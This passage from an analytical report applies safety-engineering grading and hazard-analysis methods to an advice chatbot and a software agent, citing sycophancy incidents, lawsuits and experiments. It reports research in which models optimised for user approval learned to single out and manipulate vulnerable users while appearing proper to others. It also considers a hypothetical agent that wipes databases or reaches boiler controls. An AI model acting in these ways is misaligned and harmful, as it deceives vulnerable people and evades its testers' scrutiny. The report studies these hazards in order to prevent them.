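The department's definition of a mishap includes damage to property and equipment, but doesn't explicitly include damage to data. Its definition of monetary loss includes known fines and the costs of repairing or replacing equipment and facilities, cleaning up the environment and treating injuries, but doesn't list the cost of rebuilding a database. However, the department defines a system as including its data, and an assessor could reasonably regard the records as the company's property.

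If the records count, the loss is Critical because it is between $1 million and $10 million. Nobody approves the agent's commands, so its control category is 1, and its index is also 1. If the records do not count, there is no mishap to grade, and the same agent receives an index of 5. The control categories add to the uncertainty because they refer to hardware, and the server that held the records still works.

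Where data counts, the company can lower the index by changing the arrangements around the agent:

- If an independent mechanism holds every deletion for a day so that an employee can cancel it, the agent moves to category 2 and index 2.
- If an employee must confirm each deletion and several independent safeguards back up that decision, it moves to category 3 and index 3.
- If the company keeps enough copies that the loss would be only $400,000, the severity falls to Marginal, and the index is 3 even without any approval.

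These changes do not help with the boiler controllers that the company updates over the internet. If the agent can write to the file that contains their pressure limit, the possible harm is an explosion in a school, so the severity is Catastrophic regardless of the status of data. The index is 1 whether or not each boiler has a spring-loaded valve, because control categories 1 and 2 both give an index of 1 at that severity. When older software becomes part of a system of systems, the department requires a reassessment of the control categories that includes the software's influence across the interfaces between systems. An assessor who grades the agent only as a tool for the company's own databases would miss its influence on the boilers.

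A revision of the standard could remove some of these ambiguities. The version in force is still the fifth revision with an amendment, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which a standards catalogue listed as current in June 2026. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation, the Pentagon officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) explained that the amendment dealt with harm to civilians. A working group set up in 2021, on which the military's AI office was represented, was to recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it in favour of a civilian one or replace parts of it. Its technical experts had found 62 gaps. If the Pentagon keeps the standard, the Air Force will prepare the next version in stages. The presentation doesn't describe the gaps, so it provides no evidence that the standard will cover advice or data more clearly.

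### Grading information by how people use it

Medical regulators have had to grade software without actuators for years. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national authorities, proposed a scheme in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). It covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a medical machine. The assessor looks at the role of the information in a decision and at the patient's condition:

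| Patient's situation | Information to treat or diagnose | Information that drives care | Information that informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest impact. Information "to treat or diagnose" leads to an immediate or near-term action. Information that "drives" care guides the next test or treatment, for example by sorting urgent cases from others. Information that "informs" care does not lead to immediate or near-term action. For example, software that tells doctors which kind of stroke a patient is having belongs in category IV, while a program that sends a heart patient's walking speed to a clinic belongs in category I.

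IMDRF places radiotherapy planning software in category III, as an aid to treatment in a critical condition. The program behind the overexposures in Panama was of this type. A physicist had to copy the treatment time by hand, but this does not affect the grade because the scheme does not consider control over hardware.

The advice chatbot is also easier to grade here. A situation is critical if it is life-threatening, if the people affected are fragile, or if time pressure could affect the user's ability to reflect on the information. Someone in despair may meet all three conditions. The regulators also treat a serious situation as critical when lay people use the software without professional support. A reply that lists sources of help would then fall in category II, one that judges how urgent the person's condition is in category III, and one that tells the person what to do now in category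 IV.

However, the scheme applies only if the manufacturer intends the software for a medical purpose, as shown by its specifications, instructions and other information. It covers a company that sells a therapy app but may not cover one that offers a general chatbot, even if both products send the same reply to the same person. But engineers who follow IEC 61508 have to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and a company with millions of users can foresee that some will write to its chatbot about suicide. Using the regulators' table with the engineers' broader scope would give the chatbot a more sensible grade than either MIL-STD-882E or the manufacturer's label.

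A later supplement, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), says that software alone may pose no physical hazard, so assessors should look for hazards in the information it provides, such as a wrong or late diagnosis. The possible harms include psychological injury, unnecessary invasive treatment and a shorter life. Since experts have no agreed method for estimating how often software fails, the regulators suggest setting that probability to 1 and estimating the other factors. For the chatbot, an assessor would assume that it has given a dangerous reply and estimate how likely the person is to read, believe and act on it.

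This assumption prevents a developer from obtaining a low grade with an optimistic failure rate. But it also means that a chatbot that gives one dangerous reply in a thousand gets the same grade as one that gives one in a million. The grade is therefore more useful for deciding how much scrutiny the software needs than for estimating how many people it will harm. IMDRF also wants assessors to choose the category before they consider any safeguards, so a filter on the chatbot's replies would not lower it. MIL-STD-882E allows independent safeguards to lower the category.

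### Usage levels for AI in safety functions

The grading schemes described so far were not designed specifically for AI. A technical report that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in January 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, was. India adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The assessor combines one of three technology classes, which reflect how far existing safety standards can cover the AI component, with one of six usage levels:

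- **A1:** the AI is part of a safety-relevant system and can make decisions automatically.
- **A2:** the AI is part of such a system but cannot make its decisions, for example because it only diagnoses faults.
- **B1:** developers use the AI only while building the system, and the function they build with it can make decisions automatically.
- **B2:** developers use the AI only while building the system, and automatic decisions are not possible.
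- **C:** the AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **D:** the AI cannot affect the safety function because the designers have separated the two sufficiently.

In the school's boiler, an AI program that decided when to open the relief valve would be at level A1. One that adjusted the burner to save fuel would be at level C if it made the pressure reach the limit more often, because the safety function would have to respond more often. For AI components in the least understood class, the report identifies no adequate methods at any level from A1 to C. Existing standards suffice for such components only at level D, where isolation keeps them from affecting the safety function.

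The software agent can be at several of these levels in one week. It is at level B1 if it writes code for a boiler controller's safety function, and at level D if it runs in a sealed environment with no route to the controllers. If it has access to the file that holds their pressure limit, it is at least at level C. The scale therefore reflects the agent's connections, which is an advantage over grading the model itself. But it measures only the effect on a safety function, so it can't be used to grade the loss when an agent wipes an ordinary customer database.

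The advice chatbot fits even less well, because it has no machine with a safety function to affect. The report covers only AI in, around or behind safety functions. It lists information for end users as a separate way of reducing risk, and states that it offers no method for AI used in this way. An assistant that explained the boiler's warning signs to an attendant would therefore fall outside the report, although a wrong explanation could lead to an explosion.

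ISO/IEC is still preparing a successor with binding requirements, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Work on Part 1 formally began in May 2024, and the comment period for the draft of Part 3, which contains the worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In August 2026 the British standards catalogue still listed the 2024 ISO/IEC report, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, as current.

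### Which harms count as safety

The customer database could receive index 1 or index 5 depending on how harm is defined, so the choice of which harms to count can affect the result more than any later step in the assessment. The definition of harm in IEC 61508 does not mention psychological injury, although severe depression is plausibly damage to health. It also leaves unclear whether a deleted file is property.

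European Union law is clearer on both points. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation for medically recognised damage to their psychological health and for destroyed or corrupted data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person could have a claim, but the company that lost its customer records would have to rely on its contract or on other law. According to the directive's preamble, information as such is not a product, so courts may still have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful reply is a defect in the software or only information.

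Manufacturers may have to pay for psychological injury and lost data under liability law, so they have a reason to include both in their list of losses. Liability law does not determine how much testing their software needs.

The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, by treating influence as a possible route to harm. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Such harm results from a person's decision, without the system controlling a machine. The ban does not cover a chatbot that misjudges a medical question by accident, so a developer could comply with the ban and still have a lethal hazard to grade.

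The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would abandon the narrow definitions. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they argue that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems, including bias, loss of privacy and economic harm as well as terrorism or an AI system that escapes control. They criticise the habit of treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, and argue that researchers should judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits.

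Their proposal concerns the boundaries of a research field and cannot be used directly as a hazard list. An engineer could never finish listing every harm, and no severity table converts an insult to an ethnic group into lost working days. But the argument is a reason not to leave out a harm only because older machines could not cause it. Leveson's broad definition of a loss is a workable compromise, since the assessor has to list the losses before the analysis starts.

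Practice is moving towards the broader view. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the classical meaning of safety with newer uses that include discrimination, misinformation and over-reliance on software. It points to UL 3115, a 2026 document from the American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories for evaluating AI products. UL 3115 covers purely digital products, such as a customer-service chatbot, as well as cars and medical devices. The paper restricts its own study to immediate technical harms, which suggests that even people who accept a broad definition need a narrower one for their work.

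### The number of people exposed

A boiler endangers the people near it, whereas one chatbot may answer much of the world. The best public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who used its chatbot, ChatGPT, in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*. The number of people is therefore at least:

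800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 a week

These are people who may be in danger, not people the chatbot has harmed, and some of them may have received help they would not otherwise have had. The estimate is also uncertain, since OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can alter it considerably. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If half the flagged users were false alarms, 600,000 people a week would remain, though the system also misses some people in danger.

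This number can change the grade. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person who has such a conversation in a given week has a 1 in 10 million chance of dying because of a bad reply. Under MIL-STD-882E, that is an improbable Catastrophic accident and so a Medium risk. Over a year, however, the expected number of deaths is:

1,200,000 × 52 × 1/10,000,000 ≈ 6

The department describes each level of probability separately for a single item and for a whole fleet. An accident that happens about every two months across the fleet would be at least "probable", defined for a fleet as "will occur frequently", and the risk would be High. The grades for the single item and the fleet follow from the same assumed failure rate. The department recommends stating the size of the fleet, which may be the most important figure in the assessment of a chatbot.

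OpenAI's data do not provide a real rate to replace the invented one. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the company's automated graders found that 91 per cent of the new model's replies complied with its guidelines, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. The remaining 9 per cent should not be applied to 1.2 million people, because the company deliberately chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, and because a reply can break a guideline without endangering anyone. OpenAI also estimates that non-compliant replies in real use fell by 65 per cent, but does not report how common they were before. The clinicians who judged replies for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so it is also partly uncertain what counts as a bad reply.

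The severity categories don't distinguish harms by the number of people affected either. The highest category begins at a single death and has no upper limit, so a boiler that could kill one attendant and a chatbot that could contribute to hundreds of deaths are both Catastrophic. To grade software, MIL-STD-882E replaces probability with the software's degree of control, which removes the only place where the number of people exposed could enter the calculation. A developer who applies the software matrix to a chatbot therefore has to record that number separately, before anyone decides whether the risk is tolerable.

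## Finding the hazards of a system that influences people

A grade tells developers how much safety work the advice chatbot needs. To do that work, they must know which of its behaviours could hurt someone, and how. Boiler engineers can start from records of burst vessels, but the record of reported harm from chatbots is short, and much of it consists of court claims and correlations between heavy use and distress. Researchers have also measured some effects directly in experiments.

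### An update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call such excessive agreement sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

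The update had passed OpenAI's review. Tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. The episode is evidence of a hazard but not of a loss, because the company acknowledged risks to mental health but reported no injuries.

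### What plaintiffs allege and what OpenAI answers

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They mainly allege that the company called ChatGPT safe when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the harms in the complaints, which include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and helping with or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to make them dependent. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends. The Florida Attorney General had already sued in June, alleging among other things that the chatbot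 causes behavioural addiction.

The private suits allege harm to individuals. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that acts for many of the plaintiffs, announced three suits in October over the death of a 15-year-old and injuries to mental health. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medicine.

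OpenAI disputes that its product caused such deaths. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company's response to the eight states that "no system can be perfect" and that it had built parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

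A complaint and a defence each present one side's selection of the facts. To decide whether a chatbot caused a death, a court would have to judge what would have happened without it. A safety analyst doesn't have to wait for that judgement, because a plausible path from the system to a loss is enough to list a hazard. The complaints describe two different paths. In the epilepsy case, one wrong answer allegedly led to a death. In the cases about delusion and dependence, a long run of agreeable replies allegedly caused the harm, which could happen even if no reply contained an error.

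### What experiments have measured

Researchers who assign people to a chatbot at random can separate its effect from the problems people bring to it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that was trying to push them towards a negative belief about one of eight topics. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that their beliefs moved 15.3 points in that direction on a scale from 0 to 100. Where the screen pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation, they moved only 3.3 points. Researchers often express such a difference as Cohen's d, the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

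(15.3 − 3.3) ÷ 23.8 ≈ 0.50

This is a medium-sized effect. The spread was larger than the average movement, so people evidently differed a great deal in how they responded.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of 1,035 people, found that their beliefs shifted by an average of 15.7 points after manipulative conversations. This is the average size of the shift in either direction, so part of it may be ordinary wavering. The researchers asked about beliefs immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

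A conversation might persuade people simply because it contains arguments. To test this, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's model Gemini 3 Pro with printed arguments in nine studies on public policy, investment and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model, which was secretly instructed to argue for one side. It was also instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with half of these people, and not to deceive the other half.

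On investment, both versions of the model reversed people's opinions more often than the cards did. On health, only the version told to manipulate people did. On policy, the two versions were about equally persuasive, even though one used manipulative techniques in 30.3 per cent of its replies and the other in 8.8 per cent. A developer therefore cannot measure a chatbot's influence by counting manipulative phrases. The funds and food supplements in the study were fictitious, because the researchers could not ethically expose people to real harm.

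The advice chatbot has no instructions to change anyone's mind, so the experiments on sycophancy are more relevant to it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic replies rated themselves about 1.1 points more in the right than other participants did. They were also 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship and 0.5 points more likely to return to the chatbot.

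Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, which the researchers chose because uncritical approval could do damage. The gap between people's inclination to ask the chatbot for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. Satisfaction with their social life was also lower, at 5.51 instead of 5.70. Both effects are small (d of about 0.2). People did not spend less time with others, and their emotional well-being did not differ between the versions.

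Correlations look more alarming but are harder to interpret. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised study in which Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the kind of chatbot use they assigned. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of the same ambiguity in surveys that link personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression.

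None of these experiments was large enough to rule out rare, severe injuries. If a sycophantic chatbot seriously harmed 1 user in 10,000, a trial that assigned 340 people to it would have about a 3 per cent chance of including anyone it harmed. The measured effects make the claim that flattery leads to dependence more plausible, but they don't show how many people become dependent.

### Why training on approval can reward flattery

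Developers shape a chatbot's manner through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

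An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person asks whether to resign in anger. The main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, but users give the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If *w* is the weight of the users' approval, the total scores are:

candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

The flattering reply scores higher when *w* exceeds one third. This can happen without anyone intending flattery, and a developer who looks only at user approval will see an improvement. OpenAI said in its first statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that it had concentrated too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

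Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced a more troubling version of this effect in the laboratory (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained language models to gain the approval of simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those users. When only 2 per cent of the users were easy to influence, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else. Extra safety training and automatic filtering of the training data helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others.

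Later results support part of this finding. The GPT-4o update showed that user approval can push a released product towards flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions of their chatbot without labels, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They usually chose it because they felt it understood them best, not because its advice was more useful. However, the effects of sycophancy in their studies were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI. Neither result shows that a commercial chatbot has learned to pick out vulnerable users. But a model can learn to do so in training, so testers who pose only as ordinary users could miss the behaviour completely.

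### Looking for wrong replies with FMEA and HAZOP

*Safety* describes both failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) as forward analyses, because the analyst starts from a possible mistake and asks what hazard could follow. The failure in the epilepsy suit would fill an FMEA row like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Answer questions about medicines |
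| Failure mode | Gives a wrong schedule for reducing a dose |
| Immediate effect | The person follows it and loses protection against seizures |
| Worst final effect | Death |
| Possible cause | The model writes a plausible schedule without the patient's medical history |
| Existing safeguard | The person may ask a doctor |
| Action | Give no schedule, warn against stopping suddenly and refer the person to the prescriber |

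The row is useful because it leads to a specific change that developers can test. They could write similar rows for wrong facts about poisons, first aid or drug side effects.

A HAZOP team works with guide words such as "no", "less", "late" and "reverse". One intended function of the advice chatbot is to tell a person with signs of a medical emergency to call an ambulance:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
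| Guide word | No |
| Deviation | The reply contains no advice to call an ambulance |
| Possible cause | The person mentions chest pain only in passing, in a question about sleep |
| Consequence | The person goes to bed and dies of a heart attack |
| Action | Check every message for signs of an emergency before answering the question in it |

With the guide word "late", the team would consider a reply that mentions the ambulance after ten lines about sleep, and with "reverse", one that recommends rest instead. The guide words help the team notice missing warnings, which an analyst looking only for wrong statements could overlook.

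Both methods need a description of the correct reply to establish what counts as a failure or deviation. *Safety* points out that machine-learned models have no meaningful functional specification. In medicine, developers can partly make up for this by consulting a textbook, but no textbook specifies how much sympathy to show someone after a quarrel.

Suppose someone writes to the chatbot every evening for six weeks about a quarrel with a sister. The company's specification requires replies to be polite and accurate, avoid dangerous advice, and mention professional help if the person seems unwell. Every reply meets the specification, but also takes the person's side. By the end, the person has broken off contact with the sister and avoids friends who defend her. An FMEA analyst who examines the replies one at a time will find no failure. A HAZOP team might find the problem by applying the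 guide word "more" to reassurance, but only if it chooses to study the six weeks of conversation instead of a single reply.

The evidence that such harm builds up over weeks is limited. In the three-week study, the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and persisted. Only the participants' feeling that the chatbot understood them grew from one session to the next, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Whether the effects grow over months is unknown. An analyst still has reason to look beyond single replies, because checking them one by one would also miss a change that appeared in the first week and lasted.

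### STPA on the advice chatbot

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits this case better, because it also covers accidents in which nothing has failed. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe it as a chain from losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, and finally to the constraints that prevent them. For the chatbot, the analyst might list four losses:

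- **L1:** death or physical injury of the person or someone else
- **L2:** serious psychological injury, such as a deepening depression or a delusion
- **L3:** the breakdown of close relationships
- **L4:** loss of the ability to make one's own decisions by reasoning about them

A boiler engineer would recognise only the first. The fourth is included because Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs a person by bypassing their reasoning, even if it does them no other harm.

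The hazards that could lead to these losses are:

- **H1:** a person in immediate danger is relying on the chatbot, and it is not directing them to help (L1)
- **H2:** the conversation is strengthening a false belief or a plan that endangers someone (L1, L2)
- **H3:** the chatbot is replacing the other people a person relies on for support (L2, L3)
- **H4:** the chatbot is steering a person's decisions in ways the person cannot recognise (L4)

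Trust in the chatbot is not on the list of hazards, because a chatbot is useless without some trust.

#### The control structure

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who acts on whom and what feedback each controller receives. The diagram should include the company as well as the chatbot and the person, because the company decides how the chatbot behaves.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
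|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The chatbot | Trains, instructs, updates or withdraws it | Test results, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, complaints |
| Chatbot | The conversation | Affirms, informs, questions, urges the person to seek help | The person's messages |
| Person | Their own life | Calls a friend, stops a medicine, resigns | The consequences and other people's reactions |

The table shows that information about what happens in the person's life reaches the chatbot only if the person writes about it, and reaches the company only through a complaint, a news report or a lawsuit. A boiler controller with a blocked sensor pipe at least receives a pressure reading, even though it is wrong. The thumbs-up ratings the company receives record whether a reply pleased the person, not whether it helped them.

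#### Unsafe control actions

The analyst then takes each control action and asks when it would be unsafe. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes four types of control error from Leveson's work: an unsafe action, a missing action, an action at the wrong time, and one that lasts too long or stops too soon. Two of the chatbot's control actions give eight cases:

| Type of error | Affirming the person's view | Urging the person to seek help |
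|---|---|---|
| Missing | The chatbot dismisses the person's distress, and they stop describing it (H1) | The person describes immediate danger, and the chatbot only sympathises (H1) |
| Unsafe | It agrees that the person's family is plotting against them (H2) | It sends the person to a relative who is violent towards them (H1) |
| Wrong time | It approves a plan before asking what the plan involves (H2) | It suggests calling someone only after a long exchange, when the person has stopped reading (H1) |
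| Too long or too short | It takes the person's side every evening for six weeks (H3) | It mentions help once and drops the subject when the person does (H1) |

The table now includes the quarrel with the sister, although none of the replies was wrong. It also shows that adding warnings does not always make the system safer, because urging someone to seek help can itself be an unsafe action.

Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that has AI models carry out this step. The tool creates an empty slot for each combination of control action and error type, and the model must either fill it or explain why it does not apply. The models listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, so even a modest analysis of a real chatbot would be much longer than this table.

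The company's actions need the same analysis. Releasing an update is unsafe if it makes the chatbot agree with dangerous beliefs. Withdrawing the update is too late if the harm has already continued for weeks. OpenAI made the first error in April 2025 but avoided the second by starting to restore the old version within days.

#### Loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe action might occur, or why a safe one might fail to prevent the loss. One possible reason a chatbot agrees with a person for six weeks about a quarrel with their sister is that it treats each evening's conversation as new, and so can't detect that the quarrel has become the person's main concern. Another is that it remembers the earlier evenings but has only the person's account of the sister. A third is that training made agreement its most likely response. OpenAI found that stored memories of a user can make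 sycophancy worse in some cases, so giving the chatbot a longer memory could remove the first cause but add another.

The chatbot may also give the right advice without any effect. If OpenAI's count in the Raine case is correct, ChatGPT issued the safe control action more than 100 times. The count is relevant to the company's legal defence, but safety analysis also has to consider what happens when the action doesn't work. If a controller had sent 100 commands to a stuck valve, an engineer would look for another way to lower the pressure. Similarly, a safety analyst would ask what the chatbot should do once the person has ignored the first few suggestions.

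At the company, the April update provides a documented scenario, in which managers relied on users' approval despite the testers' doubts.

#### The resulting constraints

Finally, the analyst turns the scenarios into constraints. They have to be specific enough to test, which Tetteh and colleagues say "the system should be safe" is not. For the chatbot they might be:

- If a person describes immediate danger, the same reply must urge them to contact emergency services or someone they trust.
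- If the person does not act on that advice, the chatbot must try a different approach instead of repeating it.
- The chatbot must not affirm an unverified accusation against people in the person's life.
- If a person returns repeatedly to the same conflict, the chatbot must ask about other people's views of it.
- The company must test every update in simulated conversations that last for weeks, with simulated users who include people in distress.
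- The company must not treat users' approval as evidence that an update is safe.

The experiments help to choose between constraints. A rule that let users choose a more critical chatbot would probably do little, because most people in the choice experiment preferred the sycophantic one. Making the chatbot's persuasive tactics visible might do more, given how much the disclosures reduced the shift in belief, but a company would first need a reliable way to detect those tactics. Designers decide how to enforce the constraints, for example with filters or by passing a conversation to a human.

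### The case for system safety and its limits

Engineers can reply to critics of hazard analysis that the ordinary procedure can find manipulation if analysts include psychological losses. On this view, analysts missed the hazard because they listed only deaths and broken equipment. The STPA tables give this reply some support.

Dobbe argues for this approach at length and, like Leveson, wants analysts to look beyond the software to its users, the people affected and the institutions around them. One of his examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities falsely accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Their system for classifying risk had no actuator, yet families lost their homes, couples separated and some people killed themselves. Dobbe thinks analysts would naturally have found these hazards if their model of the process had included the effect of a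 false accusation on a family's finances and health, and could then have required a fair way to contest the accusation. The example is persuasive, though Dobbe analyses it in hindsight, already knowing what to look for.

How many hazards an analyst finds without hindsight depends on the analyst. *Safety* warns that no technique guarantees a complete list of hazards or replaces human experience and creativity. Tetteh and colleagues measured the analyst's effect roughly. They had their tool analyse its own design and checked how many of 21 principles for safe analysis, which they had already derived, it rediscovered. It found 18 with a pair of strong AI models and 12 with a weaker pair, although both pairs followed the same procedure. The test used language models rather than human teams, but in it the procedure made up for only part of the difference in ability. The loss of relationships is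 on the chatbot's list because researchers and plaintiffs have described it. A loss that nobody has described yet would be missing. Dobbe's partial remedy is to include vulnerable people in the analysis, since they may think of harms that engineers don't.

STPA also does not produce probabilities. Dobbe considers this an advantage, because a single figure can hide dangerous scenarios that nobody has described. But constraints can conflict, and developers then need to know which hazard is more common. A chatbot that questions every complaint about a relative will sometimes fail a person whose relative really is violent. Whether the company should accept this depends on how many users are in each situation, which the STPA tables do not show.

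Existing test scores are a poor substitute. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 sets of safety tests for AI and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or only on pass rates. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often such requests occur in real use. For self-harm, an older model called Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of the test requests, and about 1 message in 2,000 in a collection of real conversations was of this kind:

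(1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 ≈ 0.000011

This gives about one answered request in 90,000 messages. As Yu and colleagues make clear, the figure estimates exposure and does not measure how many people come to harm. It also leaves out sycophancy, because a person who complains about their sister is not making a request that the model should refuse.

The most serious limit is that the chatbot does not fully meet two of Dobbe's four conditions for control. Dobbe requires that a controller have a goal that includes the safety constraints, be able to affect the process (here, the person), be able to observe its state, and have a model of how it works. The chatbot can have the goal, and the experiments show that it can affect people. But it observes only what a person chooses to write, and nobody has a model that predicts how a given person will respond to a given sentence. A boiler engineer, by contrast,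 can calculate how far the pressure will fall when a valve opens. Akbulut and colleagues could not carry their results over from one country to another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States.

An analyst can write the constraint that a chatbot must not deepen a person's delusion, but cannot show which replies satisfy it. Agreeing with the person might deepen the delusion, and so might contradicting them, if it convinces them that the chatbot is part of a plot against them. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by consulting clinicians and studying how users fare over time, with their consent, but they can't remove it by analysing the chatbot more thoroughly.

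Dobbe concedes that it would be naive to expect these methods to transfer easily to AI. He suggests that evidence from system safety could help people decide whether to use AI for a task at all. A hospital, for example, could decide to keep a chatbot out of its psychiatric ward. A company with a general chatbot has less choice, because people in distress write to it whether or not it offers them help. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that over a million such people write to ChatGPT each week. The company could instruct its chatbot to decline every such conversation, but declining is also a control action, and it may be unsafe for someone with nobody else to talk to.

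## Finding the hazards of an agent that acts through software

A server carries out a software agent's commands exactly as written, whereas an advice chatbot harms people only through what they do after reading its replies, which nobody can predict well. The permissions an administrator has granted also give the company a complete list of what the agent can operate. An analyst can start from that list, just as a boiler engineer starts from a list of valves.

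### Permissions as actuators

The output of an AI system has no effect until something connects it to a means of control. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes three such connections: the output can inform a person's decision, drive the actuators of a robot or chemical plant, or act through an information system. The paper analyses all three by listing the targets that the AI can affect, so a permission to delete records has the same place in the analysis as a relief valve.

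For each target, they ask how long the output takes to have an effect, how much of the system's state operators can see, how closely they watch it, and how easily they can correct a failure. The delay and the chance of correction depend largely on the tool. For the software agent, four common permissions might look like this if the company has set no limits on them:

| Tool | Effect | Reach | Speed | Reversibility |
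|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a command | Starts, changes or deletes programs and files | Every server the credentials open, and every machine that takes updates from those servers | Under a second | Programs can restart; deleted files return only from a copy |
| Change a database | Adds, alters or deletes records | Every customer in the database, and every program that reads it | Seconds, even for a million records | Good if a recent copy exists, otherwise none |
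| Send a message | Informs, instructs or misleads people, or passes data to them | Anyone with an address | Seconds to arrive, hours or days until someone acts | None once someone has read it |
| Spend money | Buys goods or services | Any seller, up to the limit of the account | Seconds | Depends on the seller |

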